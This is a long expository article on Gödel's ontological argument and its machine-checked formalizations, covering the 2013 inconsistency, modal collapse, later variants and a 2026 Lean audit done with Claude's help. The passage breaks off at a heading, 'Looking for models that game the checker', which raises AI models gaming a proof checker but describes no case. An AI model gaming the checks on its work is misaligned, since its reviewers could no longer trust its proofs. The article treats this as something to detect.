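Kurt Gödel wrote his argument for the existence of God largely in symbols, so an interpreter has much less to supply than with Lowe or Gewirth. But the axioms in his 1970 manuscript contradict one another, which nobody noticed for about forty years. The repaired axioms are consistent, but they have the unwanted consequence that whatever is true is necessarily true.

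### Scott's version

In spring 1970 Gödel met the logician Dana Scott in Princeton and asked him, in confidence, to preserve some papers in case he fell ill and died. One was a very brief sketch of an ontological argument. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) recounts that Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar without permission. Word spread quickly, and Scott is still embarrassed about having presented it. A fuller manuscript dated 1970 was later found among Gödel's papers, with notes showing that he had worked on the argument since the 1940s or even the 1930s.

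The argument has one undefined notion, that of a positive property. Gödel explained that he meant positive in a moral and aesthetic sense, independently of how the world happens to be. Below, P(φ) means that the property φ is positive, and ¬φ is the property of lacking φ. Scott's version has five axioms and three definitions:

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both | P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ) |
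| Axiom 2 | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive | P(φ) ∧ □∀x (φ(x) → ψ(x)) → P(ψ) |
| Definition 1 | A God-like being has every positive property | G(x) ↔ ∀φ (P(φ) → φ(x)) |
| Axiom 3 | Being God-like is positive | P(G) |
| Axiom 4 | Positive properties are necessarily positive | P(φ) → □P(φ) |
| Definition 2 | An essence of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies every property of x | φ ess x ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ (ψ(x) → □∀z (φ(z) → ψ(z))) |
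| Definition 3 | A being has necessary existence if each of its essences necessarily has an instance | NE(x) ↔ ∀φ (φ ess x → □∃y φ(y)) |
| Axiom 5 | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) |

The axioms hold at every world and for all properties φ and ψ. Three theorems and a corollary follow:

- Theorem 1: P(φ) → ◇∃x φ(x). Every positive property possibly has an instance.
- Corollary: ◇∃x G(x). Possibly, a God-like being exists.
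- Theorem 2: G(x) → G ess x. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being.
- Theorem 3: □∃x G(x). Necessarily, a God-like being exists.

To prove Theorem 1, suppose that φ is positive at a world w but that nothing has φ at any world accessible from w. Then "whatever has φ lacks φ" is vacuously true at those worlds, so φ necessarily implies ¬φ, and ¬φ is positive by Axiom 2. By Axiom 1, however, φ and ¬φ cannot both be positive. The corollary follows by applying the theorem to the property of being God-like, which is positive by Axiom 3.

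For Theorem 2, let g be God-like at w, and let ψ be any property that g has there.

1. If ψ were not positive, ¬ψ would be positive by Axiom 1, and g would have ¬ψ. So ψ is positive.
2. By Axiom 4, ψ is also positive at every world accessible from w.
3. Whatever is God-like at one of those worlds therefore has ψ. So being God-like necessarily implies ψ, as Definition 2 requires.

Theorem 3 combines these results. Take any world w.

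1. By the corollary, some God-like being g exists at a world v accessible from w.
2. Necessary existence is positive, so g has it at v.
3. Being God-like is an essence of g, so by Definition 3 a God-like being exists at every world accessible from v.
4. By symmetry, w is one of those worlds, so a God-like being exists at w.

Since w could be any world, a God-like being exists in every world. The last proof follows the same pattern as the *Proslogion* III argument that Rushby analysed, which assumes that God possibly exists and that if God exists, God exists necessarily. Gödel derives both claims from axioms about positive properties. Leibniz had complained that Anselm's argument was incomplete because it took God's possibility for granted.

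### What the provers found in 2013 and 2014

In the work mentioned earlier, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote a detailed proof on paper before turning to the programs. LEO-II was the first prover to derive the theorems automatically, followed by Satallax. The authors built the proof step by step in Coq, while automatic tools filled in the steps in Isabelle.

The timings appear in a longer paper, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's *Automating Gödel’s Ontological Proof of God’s Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014). Each prover took about a tenth of a second or less to prove Theorem 1 when given only the axioms the proof needs. Both provers could also derive Theorem 3 when a person supplied the corollary and Theorem 2 as premises, but neither could derive it directly from the axioms.

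Gödel's commentators had treated the argument as one in S5, and some had criticized it for that. The provers needed only KB, because the proof above uses the symmetry of the accessibility relation once and assumes nothing else about that relation. The dependency lists in a later Lean 4 version confirm this.

Theorem 3 does depend on symmetry, however. Without it, Nitpick finds a countermodel with two worlds, each accessible from itself. The first world is accessible from the second, but not vice versa, and the only being is God-like and exists only in the first world. All the axioms hold, yet no God-like being exists in the second world. This accessibility relation is reflexive and transitive, so Theorem 3 also fails in S4.

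Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo concluded that the criticism of S5 was "provably pointless". That is true of objections to transitivity but not of objections to symmetry, because KB keeps the corresponding law, which the argument uses to get from "possibly, God necessarily exists" to "God exists". Benzmüller and Scott call this law "rather uncontroversial", while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an equivalent form of it far from obvious.

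### The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript

Gödel's definition of essence in the 1970 manuscript lacks the clause φ(x), which says that a thing has its essence:

- φ ess x ↔ ∀ψ (ψ(x) → □∀z (φ(z) → ψ(z)))

Everything else below has an equivalent in the manuscript. Let ∅ be an empty property, one that nothing has in any possible world, such as being different from oneself.

1. ∅ is an essence of everything. Nothing ever has ∅, so it is true by default that whatever has ∅ has ψ, for every ψ.
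2. Take any world w. Necessary existence is positive by Axiom 5, so by Theorem 1 some being x has it at a world v accessible from w.
3. Since ∅ is an essence of x, Definition 3 requires something to have ∅ at every world accessible from v.
4. Nothing can have ∅, so no world is accessible from v.
5. But Axiom 5 and Theorem 1 also hold at v, so some world *is* accessible from v. This is a contradiction.

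The derivation uses Axioms 1, 2 and 5 and the two definitions. It assumes nothing about accessibility, so the manuscript is inconsistent whether the logic is K, KB, S4 or S5. The derivation also doesn't depend on the concept of God, since it doesn't use Definition 1 or Axiom 3.

Scott's clause blocks the first step because it requires an essence of x to be a property that x has, and nothing has ∅. Scott added the clause because he found it natural, without knowing that it removed a contradiction. Nitpick's smallest model of his axioms has one world, accessible from itself, and one being, which is God-like.

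LEO-II found the contradiction in 2013, though the argument had circulated since the early 1970s. The philosopher Robert Adams had come close to finding it in his introduction to the manuscript in Gödel's *Collected Works* (1995). He noticed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that undesirable conclusions followed, but he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent. Gödel may have forgotten the missing clause, since it occurs in his earlier notes. Benzmüller and Scott leave open whether he omitted it on purpose.

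Someone who ran the programs on the whole theory could also have missed the inconsistency. In the 2014 experiments, LEO-II refuted the five axioms and definitions used above in 7.5 seconds. Given all of Scott's axioms with Gödel's definition of essence, it ran out of time, as did Satallax and Nitpick.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that LEO-II's refutation took them a long time to understand and verify. They had to reconstruct it in Isabelle and improve the notation that hides the embedding of modal logic before they could present it to people who do not work with theorem provers.

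In 2025 Benzmüller and Scott returned to the manuscript and formalized it as closely as they could. They restored consistency in two ways, one of which was to add Scott's clause. With that clause added, the provers failed to show that a God-like being is possible until Benzmüller and Scott took account of a footnote. Gödel's manuscript has no axiom saying that being God-like is positive. It has one saying that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive, and the footnote extends this to "any number of summands". Being God-like amounts to having all the positive properties together, so it is positive if the axiom covers infinite conjunctions. Scott had instead assumed that being God-like is positive.

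Their other repair keeps Gödel's definition of essence and changes "necessarily implies" so that an empty property no longer implies anything. Before they added the footnote extending the conjunction axiom, Nitpick found an odd model of this version in which the only being does not exist and the empty property is positive. The extended axiom rules this model out. Both repaired versions depend on the footnote, which an auditor might have skipped as an aside.

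### Modal collapse

Scott's axioms imply A → □A for every statement A. Suppose that it is raining in Vienna at a world w.

1. Some God-like being g exists at w, since one exists at every world.
2. It is raining, so g has the property of *being such that it is raining in Vienna*.
3. By Theorem 2, being God-like necessarily implies every property of g. So at each world accessible from w, whatever is God-like is such that it is raining in Vienna.
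4. By Theorem 3, each of those worlds contains a God-like being. So it is raining in Vienna at all of them.

The same reasoning applies to any other truth. Logicians call this consequence modal collapse, because the distinction between what is true and what must be true disappears. A consistency test cannot reveal it. In Nitpick's model with a single world, every truth is trivially necessary, so the model satisfies both the axioms and the collapse. Somebody has to think of the consequence and ask for a proof. Satallax then derives modal collapse from Definition 2 and Theorems 2 and 3 in just over three seconds.

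The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out the collapse in 1987 and took it to refute the argument. The premises imply that every truth is necessary, but it could have been dry in Vienna today, so he concluded that at least one premise is false. Many critics add that the collapse leaves no room for free will, since nobody could ever have acted otherwise.

Definitions 2 and 3 already come close to the collapse. An essence has to imply *every* property of a thing, including those it has by accident. *Sobel on Gödel’s Ontological Proof* describes Gödel's "necessary existence" as something like "contingency-free existence", which is much stronger than existing at every world. Imagine a being that exists at every world but hears a prayer at only some of them. It exists necessarily in the ordinary sense, but it fails Definition 3 because its essence implies hearing the prayer, and at some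 worlds nothing does. Under these definitions, Axiom 5 makes it a perfection to have no contingent properties. A reader who doesn't unfold both definitions may miss this and accept the axiom because necessary existence sounds like a perfection.

One could also deny that "being such that it is raining in Vienna" is a property. Zalta's theory of abstract objects has expressions that name no property, and some philosophers blame the collapse on the assumption that every condition defines a property. Benzmüller and Scott acknowledge this view and leave experiments with a restricted logic to future work.

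The philosopher Srećko Kovač gave a different reply in 2012, arguing that Gödel may have intended the collapse. One of Gödel's notes is fairly good evidence for this. In it, he considers assuming that a thing has all its properties necessarily, but he calls this "the inferior way" and says that the principle should follow from the existence of God. So he wanted to prove a principle close to the collapse. Benzmüller and Scott also think it reasonable to assume that he wanted the collapse.

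If Gödel believed that every truth is necessary, his axioms express his view faithfully, which answers the charge of carelessness. It does not answer Sobel's objection, because a reader who thinks that some truths could have been false still has a reason to reject one of the axioms.

### Anderson's and Fitting's escapes

In 1990, C. Anthony Anderson kept the half of Axiom 1 that says a property and its negation are never both positive, and dropped the half that says one of them always is. This makes the axiom more plausible, because it is hard to see why having an even number of hairs should be either morally positive or the negation of something morally positive.

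The proof of Theorem 1 uses only the half that Anderson kept, but the proof of Theorem 2 needs the other. He therefore also changed two definitions:

- G(x) ↔ ∀φ (P(φ) ↔ □φ(x)). A being is God-like if the positive properties are exactly those it has necessarily.
- φ ess x ↔ ∀ψ (□ψ(x) ↔ □∀z (φ(z) → ψ(z))). An essence of x necessarily implies exactly the properties that x has necessarily.

A God-like being can now have accidental properties. For example, it can have the property "being such that it is raining in Vienna" in one world and lack it in another, and this property is then neither positive nor negative. The being's essence no longer has to imply this property, so the derivation of the collapse fails at step 3.

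Melvin Fitting's 2002 version keeps both halves of Axiom 1 but changes what can be positive. A property's extension at a world is the things it is true of there, so the extension of "is a pope" changes from one world to another. Scott's version applies "positive" to the property with all its varying extensions, which logicians call its intension, while Fitting's applies it to a fixed extension, in effect a set of things.

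This also blocks step 3. When it is raining in Vienna, everything has the property of being such that it is raining in Vienna, so the extension of this property is the set of all things. Being God-like necessarily implies belonging to that set. But a God-like being also belongs to the set in worlds where it is not raining in Vienna, so belonging to it does not imply that it is raining there.

In *Computer-Supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019), Benzmüller and Fuenmayor formalized both versions in Isabelle/HOL. They proved in each that a God-like being necessarily exists, with symmetry as the only condition on the accessibility relation. For each version, they used Nitpick to find a countermodel to modal collapse with two worlds and one being.

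Their paper also shows that the two escapes have more in common than they seem to. An *ultrafilter* here is a collection of properties that contains either each property or its negation but not both, the conjunction of any two of its members, and whatever its members imply. Scott's positive properties form an ultrafilter. Anderson's do not, but if each property's present extension is held fixed across all worlds, the resulting properties that are positive do form one. Fitting's positive extensions also form an ultrafilter. So Anderson and Fitting, in different ways, both require everything to be classified as positive or negative only for fixed extensions.

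Fitting's version makes it harder to read "positive" in a moral sense. If the just people in some world happen to be exactly the left-handed people, justice and left-handedness have the same extension there, so either both are positive or neither is. Anderson's version keeps the moral sense, but his definition of "God-like" is stricter than Gödel's because it requires every necessary property of God to be positive.

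### Three premises instead of five

Benzmüller, in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020), used the link with ultrafilters to look for a simpler argument. Since Scott's axioms imply that the positive properties form an ultrafilter, he made this an axiom and used the provers to find which other premises had become unnecessary. He could drop axioms 1, 4 and 5, the definitions of essence and necessary existence, and the symmetry of accessibility.

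Further experiments weakened the new axiom too. Benzmüller (2022), in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument*, presents a version with three premises:

- Being different from oneself is not positive.
- Whatever a positive property implies is positive: P(φ) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → ψ(x)) → P(ψ).
- Being God-like is positive.

Suppose that nothing is God-like. Then every God-like being is different from itself, because there are none. By the middle premise, being different from oneself is positive, which contradicts the first premise. So something is God-like. The premises hold at every world, so this is necessarily true.

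The proof works in K, but one cannot prove in K that a God-like being is *possible*, since nothing is possible at a world from which no world is accessible. One can prove this in KT, which adds only that each world is accessible from itself. Nitpick confirms that the premises are consistent and do not imply modal collapse.

None of the premises contains a modal operator, so the argument at any one world fits into a few lines of Lean:

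```
example (Being : Type) (Positive : (Being → Prop) → Prop)
    (Godlike : Being → Prop)
    (p1 : ¬ Positive (fun x => x ≠ x))
    (p2 : ∀ F H : Being → Prop,
      Positive F → (∀ x, F x → H x) → Positive H)
    (p3 : Positive Godlike) :
    ∃ x, Godlike x :=
  Classical.byContradiction (fun noGod =>
    p1 (p2 Godlike (fun x => x ≠ x) p3
      (fun x h => (noGod ⟨x, h⟩).elim)))
```

Benzmüller leaves it to philosophers and theologians to judge whether the simplification makes the argument more persuasive. There are good reasons to think the simplification makes the argument less persuasive.

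The middle premise looks like Axiom 2 but lacks the box. Under Axiom 2, a property is positive if a positive property *necessarily* implies it, whereas the new premise requires only that the implication happens to hold. So if justice is positive and every just being happens to be left-handed, left-handedness is positive too.

Scott's axioms imply the new premise, but only through their conclusion that a God-like being exists. Suppose that such a being exists, that φ is positive, and that everything with φ has ψ. The being has φ, so it also has ψ. By Axiom 1 it has only positive properties, so ψ is positive. This derivation gives a reason to accept the premise only to someone who already believes in a God-like being. The simplified argument therefore uses a consequence of God's existence as a premise for proving it.

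`Godlike` is an undefined variable in the Lean proof, so the argument is vacuous in Rushby's sense. Anyone who grants that being a perfect island is positive can use the same argument to prove that a perfect island exists. Scott's version is not vacuous in this way, because its proof of Theorem 2 uses Definition 1. Definition 1 could still support the Lean proof's third premise if one derived that premise from an axiom about conjunctions, as Gödel did.

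The conclusion is also weaker, because without Axiom 4 different properties can be positive at different worlds. Suppose "positive" means "true of this chair" at one world and "true of that teapot" at another, where the chair does not exist. All three premises are true at both worlds. The chair is God-like at the first and the teapot at the second, so "necessarily, a God-like being exists" is true although neither exists necessarily. Axiom 4 excludes this case in Scott's version.

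Even Scott's axioms barely constrain what "positive" means. Benzmüller and Scott define an "Evil-like" being as one that has every property that is *not* positive. Gödel's axioms imply that no such being can exist, because it would need to have the empty property. But if one states the axioms for non-positive properties instead, the provers derive that an Evil-like being necessarily exists. It has the same properties as Gödel's God, under another name. Any reason to accept the axioms for goodness but not for evil therefore has to come from outside the formal theory.

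### Does God need the collapse?

Benzmüller has since criticized his own simplification. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, argue that Gödel, following Leibniz, conceived of God as an absolute maximum, and that an ultrafilter of positive properties expresses this idea. The versions of Anderson, Fitting and Benzmüller allow models in which the positive properties fall short of that maximum. In those models, they say, the premises prove the existence of a "smaller" God. On their reading, modal collapse is part of Gödel's argument, and a version without it is no longer about God as Gödel conceived him.

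This interpretation of Gödel has support, but the evidence is mixed. They quote a note in which he remarks that one need *not* assume that either a property or its negation is always positive. Anderson dropped this same assumption, although Gödel's note works with a different main axiom.

They also object to the middle premise of the simplified version. If existence is a positive property, they argue, then every property would be positive, because a thing must exist to have any property. This reverses the implication. Under the premise, any property implied by a positive property is also positive, but existing does not imply being cruel, even if being cruel implies existing. They acknowledge that the objection rests on a metaphysical interpretation that the formulas do not capture.

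They reply that determinism threatens free will only in a limited world. If reality is absolutely infinite and contains all times and possibilities, they argue, nothing outside restricts it. They cite a conversation in which Gödel told the mathematician Rudy Rucker that free will is compatible with knowing in advance exactly what one will do. But modal collapse is a stronger claim than foreknowledge. A friend may know that I will order tea even though I could order coffee. If every truth is necessary, I could not order coffee, however large the world is.

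Their main claim is that a maximum of positive properties inevitably leads to modal collapse. Benzmüller had already found a counterexample in 2020, if "maximum" means an ultrafilter. When he assumed that the positive properties form an ultrafilter and dropped Axiom 4, Nitpick produced a model without collapse, with two worlds and one being. The ultrafilter may differ between the worlds, so a God-like being can have every positive property in each world and still have different properties in different worlds. Scott's version forces the collapse by combining the requirement that exactly one of each property and its negation is positive with Axiom 4, which keeps the same properties positive in every world.

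Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller may mean something stronger by "maximum", since they speak of an absolutely infinite world that contains everything. They concede that Gödel's axioms permit such a world without requiring it, and they leave formalizing it to future work. No program can test whether this stronger notion implies the collapse until someone formalizes it.

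## Gödel's argument in 2026: proofs written by AI and audited by machine

In 2026 Benzmüller rewrote his and Scott's experiments in Lean 4 with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. He then settled three questions the two had left open. Lean's kernel could check every step of the new proofs, but not whether the statements matched the originals or whether the proofs stayed within the logic Gödel had used.

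### Checking the Lean version

The original experiments fill thirty Isabelle/HOL files. According to Benzmüller, Claude helped produce the whole Lean version, including the proofs, but "no claim rests on its reliability". Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but he also had to check the statements, because Claude could have mistranslated an axiom.

He used a program that parses each statement in both versions into a tree showing what every operator applies to, then compares the trees. All 548 pairs matched. To test the program, he introduced errors into the Lean files, and it reported changed connectives, moved parentheses and swapped variables.

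The program could also misread Isabelle's notation, because Isabelle resolves some ambiguous formulas by their types. To test for this, the program wrote out its parse of 417 formulas with full parentheses, and Isabelle confirmed that each one matched the original. Some things still had to be checked by hand, including the declared types, the operator precedences and twelve statements that contain no modal formula. Three of those twelve are claims that the axioms in Gödel's manuscript are inconsistent. Benzmüller claims only that the statements are identical as parsed, not that Lean and Isabelle give them the same meaning.

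The files also contain 45 statements that Benzmüller and Scott had refuted or left open. Lean lets an author put a placeholder where a proof should be, and a later theorem could rely on the unproved statement. The Lean version uses placeholders only in unnamed examples, which no later proof can cite. The dependency lists show that no named theorem relies on a placeholder.

Lean has no model finder, so the 35 refutations among these statements still depend on Nitpick. Another article written with Claude's help, Benzmüller's *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026), shows how to remove this dependence. It returns to the claim, also made by Odifreddi and Gomes, that an ultrafilter of positive properties forces modal collapse. Benzmüller wrote out a countermodel that Nitpick had found and proved in Isabelle that it has the required features, so nobody has to trust the model finder for that result.

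### One row of the dependency table

For every theorem in the Lean version, a script prints the axioms its proof used. Here is one row of the resulting table, with Gödel's labels replaced by the numbers of the matching axioms in Scott's version:

| Theorem | Condition on accessibility | Other axioms used |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly, a God-like being exists | Symmetry | The conjunction axiom; Axioms 1, 2, 4 and 5 |

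The conjunction axiom says that any conjunction of positive properties is positive, and it serves the same purpose as Scott's Axiom 3. The row comes from a version in which some general statements cover all individuals and others cover only those that exist at the world in question.

Such a list gives only an upper bound on what a theorem needs, because it describes one proof, and Benzmüller reports several needless entries in early drafts. His first proofs that the positive properties form an ultrafilter used reflexivity, although the Isabelle proofs needed only symmetry. His first proof of the inconsistency assumed that at least one individual exists, only because an automatic simplification step happened to use that fact. He removed both assumptions. He also checked the entries against the facts that the Isabelle proofs cite, but this comparison can't show whether a proof needs the assumption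 that something exists, because Isabelle builds it into every type and its proofs never cite it.

Only a countermodel can show that a theorem needs a condition. Nitpick had found one showing that Scott's main theorem needs symmetry. The table also listed symmetry for the theorem in the row above, but nobody had found a countermodel for that theorem, and it later turned out not to need symmetry.

### Three open questions and a problem with the answers

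The questions that Benzmüller and Scott had left open mostly concern whether the argument works in S4, which lacks symmetry. Scott's own version fails there, but three other cases were undecided:

- Gödel's axioms with Scott's clause added to the definition of essence.
- Gödel's axioms with the other repair, which changes "necessarily implies" so that an empty property implies nothing. Here they also could not determine whether a thing's essence is unique, even in S5.
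- Scott's version with the conjunction axiom in place of Axiom 3.

In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) recounts presenting these questions at a Gödel conference in Berlin in July 2026 and suggesting that current AI systems might help. Proofs of the S4 questions followed within a day, but he did not circulate them because they seemed to depend on nominals, which are terms that name a single world.

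In the shallow embedding, "this is world w" counts as a proposition because it is a function from worlds to truth values. So a proof can substitute it into any axiom that quantifies over all propositions, even though Gödel's modal language cannot express it.

The following sentence shows the difference. It says that some true proposition p settles every question: for any proposition q, either p implies q at every world or p rules q out at every world. In Lean, with w as the world where p has to be true, it reads:

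```
example (World : Type) (w : World) :
    ∃ p : World → Prop, p w ∧
      ∀ q : World → Prop, (∀ v, p v → q v) ∨ (∀ v, p v → ¬ q v) :=
  ⟨fun v => v = w, rfl, fun q =>
    (Classical.em (q w)).elim
      (fun h => Or.inl (fun v (e : v = w) => e ▸ h))
      (fun h => Or.inr (fun v (e : v = w) => e ▸ h))⟩
```

The proof takes p to be "this is world w", which is true only at w. If q is true at w, then p implies q at every world. If q is false at w, then p implies not-q at every world.

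Suppose each world is an infinite sequence of coin tosses, and every proposition depends on only finitely many of them. Applying "not", "and" or "necessarily" to such propositions always gives another of the same kind, so the modal language works as usual. But no true proposition settles every question, because each leaves later tosses open, so the sentence is false on this interpretation even though the embedding proves it. Benzmüller uses a more formal version of this example to show that the embedding can prove sentences of the modal language that the modal logic alone does not support.

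A reader cannot tell from a theorem's statement whether its proof used a nominal. One remedy is to redo the proof in a calculus designed for the modal logic, as Annika Kanckos and Woltzenlogel Paleo had done by hand for four proofs. Benzmüller wanted to check hundreds of proofs, so he wrote a program to inspect the ones he already had.

### The detector and its audit of the older proofs

The program, which he calls a detector, reads the complete record of a proof. Whenever the proof applies a general statement about propositions, properties or sets of properties to a particular term, the detector checks that the term uses only the vocabulary of the modal language. It flags equations between worlds, uses of the accessibility relation, references to a fixed world and anything else it does not recognize.

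An earlier design of the detector searched for known patterns of forbidden terms. Reviewers pointed out eight terms that it let through, and the detector now works from a list of what is permitted. Each proof assistant has its own version. Each run tests the detector on sample terms, and the Isabelle version must flag 45 of them and pass 43 others.

Benzmüller ran the detector on all 427 facts in the original Isabelle files, including axioms and definitions. None of the proofs had substituted a nominal. The detector certified 313 facts and flagged terms in the other 114, but automated tools had introduced all of those terms for bookkeeping. A typical one picks out "some world where this fails", which a prover may use to remove a quantifier. Each of the 114 now has a written-out proof that passes. All 294 Lean proofs also passed, so everything that Benzmüller and Scott had proved has a proof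 that substitutes only terms of the modal language.

The detector also helped correct the row of the dependency table shown above. Benzmüller had found a proof of "possibly, a God-like being exists" that did without symmetry, but it used the property of being at a world accessible from w. The detector flagged that property. This prompted him to look for another proof, and he found a simpler one:

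1. At any world w there is a God-like being, though perhaps one that does not exist there. This follows from the conjunction axiom and Axioms 1 and 2.
2. That being has necessary existence, so a God-like being exists at every world accessible from w.
3. Some world is accessible from w. Otherwise every property would be positive at w, which contradicts Axiom 1.

The proof places no condition on accessibility. Benzmüller and Scott had recorded symmetry as a requirement because their own proof used it.

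### The gap found in October

No kernel checks the detector. Benzmüller says he developed it, the Lean formalization and parts of the Isabelle work in continuous interaction with Claude, which also helped with the drafting. He checked and revised every claim and takes responsibility for the content. He corrected the detector several times while writing the article. Five of the corrections came from an external reader's reviews, and one came from a proof that Björn Lindheim sent him on 29 October 2026.

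Lindheim had used a system of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, whose work Claude also audited, to examine an earlier version of the article. That version conjectured that any proof that used a nominal would contain a substitution that the detector would flag. Lindheim's proof that some truth settles every question was a counterexample, because the detector did not flag it.

The proof used the rule that if two functions f and g are equal, then f(x) = g(x) for any x. It showed that two functions on propositions are equal, then applied both to the proposition "this is world w". The detector should have examined that proposition. However, it used a handmade list of where to look in rules from the proof assistants' libraries, and the list did not include the x in this rule.

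Benzmüller changed both versions to use the statement of each rule to determine where to look. This change also revealed many more of the automated tools' bookkeeping terms. The number of original facts the detector certified fell from 403 to the 313 given above, and he added replacement proofs for the other 90.

This repair was not enough, because another rule allows a to be replaced with b inside a larger expression when a = b. A nominal can appear in the larger expression without being substituted for anything, and Benzmüller found such a proof of the same sentence. He therefore added a stricter mode that checks terms throughout the proof, including its intermediate formulas.

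He also proved that if a proof meets the stricter check's condition, its conclusion is true on every interpretation of the modal language that makes the axioms true, including interpretations like the coin tosses, where no proposition singles out a world. All the results he describes as free of nominals passed the check. The stricter mode flagged four more proofs among the older Isabelle ones, and each of their theorems has a replacement proof.

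This gives a much better guarantee than the original conjecture, but an auditor still has to trust the program that applies the test. For the Isabelle version of the ordinary check, Benzmüller also had to decide which terms belong to the argument and which to the prover's machinery. He calls that boundary "a judgement and not a theorem" and says nobody has validated it independently of the detector.

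### Why the first accepted answers were too cheap

Benzmüller found nominal-free answers to all three questions. In each case the argument works in S4, and even in K, which assumes nothing about accessibility. Essences are also unique in the second case. But he found these answers unconvincing because they depend on an odd case of the conjunction axiom.

The formal version of Gödel's footnote about "any number of summands" is an axiom that the conjunction of any collection of positive properties is positive. The axiom also covers the empty collection, which has no members that aren't positive. A thing has the conjunction of a collection if it has every property in the collection, so everything has the conjunction of the empty collection. The axiom therefore implies that a property shared by everything is positive.

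The formal axiom also allows a collection to have different members at different worlds. Suppose some world w has no God-like being, and let N be the property of being such that no God-like being exists.

1. Take a collection that is empty at every world without a God-like being. At every other world it contains both "God-like" and "not God-like".
2. The conjunction of this collection is the same as N at every world. Where there is no God-like being, everything has both. Where there is one, nothing has either.
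3. The collection is empty at w, so all its members there are positive by default. By the conjunction axiom, N is positive at w.
4. N necessarily implies not being God-like. By Axiom 2, not being God-like is therefore positive.
5. Being God-like is also positive, because it is the conjunction of all the positive properties. This contradicts Axiom 1.

So a God-like being exists at w, and since w could be any world, one exists necessarily. The automated provers had not found this proof, which requires inventing a collection that changes from world to world. Benzmüller gave six provers the ten statements that formalize the first two questions, and they proved none of the statements.

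The proof does not need symmetry, so anyone who rejected the argument on that ground now has to dispute the conjunction axiom or one of the other two.

Benzmüller himself disputes the conjunction axiom. He thinks that it and Axiom 1 alone should not prove that God is possible, because Gödel's argument uses Axiom 2 for that step. In the formal version, however, they do. Suppose that no God-like being is possible. The conjunction of the single property "God-like" is then true of nothing at any accessible world, so the conjunction axiom makes the empty property positive. The axiom also makes the universal property positive, because that property is the conjunction of no properties. The two properties are negations of each other, so they cannot both be positive under Axiom 1, and the supposition must be false.

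Leibniz had objected that Anselm never proved that God is possible. Here that proof comes from allowing conjunctions with one member and with none. The formal axiom that allows them was not a slip by Claude, since Anderson and Michael Gettings had proposed a similar one in the 1990s. The proof passes the kernel's check, but someone still had to ask whether Gödel meant to include empty conjunctions.

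### Requiring at least two conjuncts

Benzmüller replaced the axiom with one that applies only if the collection has at least two different members at the world in question. He says the wording of the footnote favours this reading, because a conjunction joins two or more things, but he does not claim that Gödel formulated the restriction. Gödel's notes from 1952–53 contain a similar axiom with no limit on the collection, which is some evidence against this reading.

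He also tried other readings, including one that allows any number of conjuncts but requires each to be positive at the current world and at every accessible one. The table shows whether the S4 argument proves that a God-like being necessarily exists if one is possible. The last row instead shows whether it proves that one necessarily exists, without that condition.

| Version of the argument | Any number of conjuncts | At least two conjuncts | Any number, all positive at accessible worlds too |
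|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's axioms, Scott's clause in "essence" | Yes, even in K | Yes, even in K | No |
| Gödel's axioms, changed "necessarily implies" | Yes, even in K | Yes, even in K, after a further repair | Yes, but the known proof uses a nominal |
| Scott's version with the conjunction axiom | Yes, even in K | Yes, even in K | No |

If a conjunction must have at least two conjuncts, the proof in the first row needs a new collection. If some positive property other than the universal one is available at w, the collection at w can contain that property and the universal one, which brings it to two members without adding anything to the conjunction. If the universal property were the only positive one, a separate argument shows that something would still exist at w. It would be God-like, since everything has the universal property.

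In the second row, the restriction has the drawback of again allowing the odd model that the conjunction axiom had ruled out, whose only being does not exist. The model's only positive property is the empty one, so the new axiom never applies, and no God-like being is possible in it. Benzmüller wrote the model out in Lean, and the kernel verified it.

He traced the problem to the changed "necessarily implies". Gödel's definition of essence needs that change to avoid the inconsistency, but the 2025 repair had also put it into Axiom 2. When he confined it to the definition of essence, he recovered all the answers, including the uniqueness of essences. He acknowledges that this produces a new theory, not quite the one he and Scott had asked about.

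In the first version, and in the second after the further repair, the restricted axiom and the other axioms together imply the unrestricted one, so the two axioms have the same consequences in these theories. Benzmüller had proved this only with a nominal. Within days of receiving the article's remaining open questions, Lindheim's agents proved it without one. The restriction still meets Benzmüller's test, because the restricted axiom and Axiom 1 alone do not imply that God is possible.

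Anyone who finds the original proof contrived may therefore object to its replacement for the same reason, since it also uses a collection whose members change from world to world. The last column of the table shows the results when the members must be the same at every world. "Not God-like" is never positive at a world where "God-like" is positive, so the collection from the original proof no longer qualifies. Nitpick finds countermodels in S4 for the first and third versions. With symmetry, the first version works again.

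The reading in the last column fails Benzmüller's test about God's possibility, but combining the two restrictions passes it and still gives the answer "no" for the first version in S4. Benzmüller prefers his own reading because nothing in the footnote suggests the extra condition, but he recommends the combined reading to anyone who wants to vindicate what he and Scott had expected about S4. For the first version, the answer in S4 depends on whether a collection may change from world to world, which the footnote does not specify.

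## Language models as translators of arguments into logic

Benzmüller could check the Lean statements he wrote with Claude's help because formal Isabelle versions of the same statements already existed. Most arguments exist only in prose, so when a language model translates one into logic, the auditor has to compare the model's axioms with English sentences, which is much harder to automate.

Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization. The model reads the premises and the conclusion and chooses predicates and names for whatever they mention. It writes each premise as an axiom and the conclusion as a theorem, then writes a proof. If the proof assistant rejects the file, the model gets the error messages and tries again. The proof assistant's kernel never receives the English text and checks only that the theorem follows from the axioms.

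Translation is still worthwhile, because a model that reviews an argument in prose can miss a gap. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes a test on a flawed proof from the *Journal of Economic Theory*, for which a correction appeared in 2020. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.8 called the proof correct and acknowledged a gap only when asked about continuity. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found gaps when first asked. A kernel would have rejected a proof with a missing step, unless the translation had silently supplied it.

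### Looking for models that game the checker

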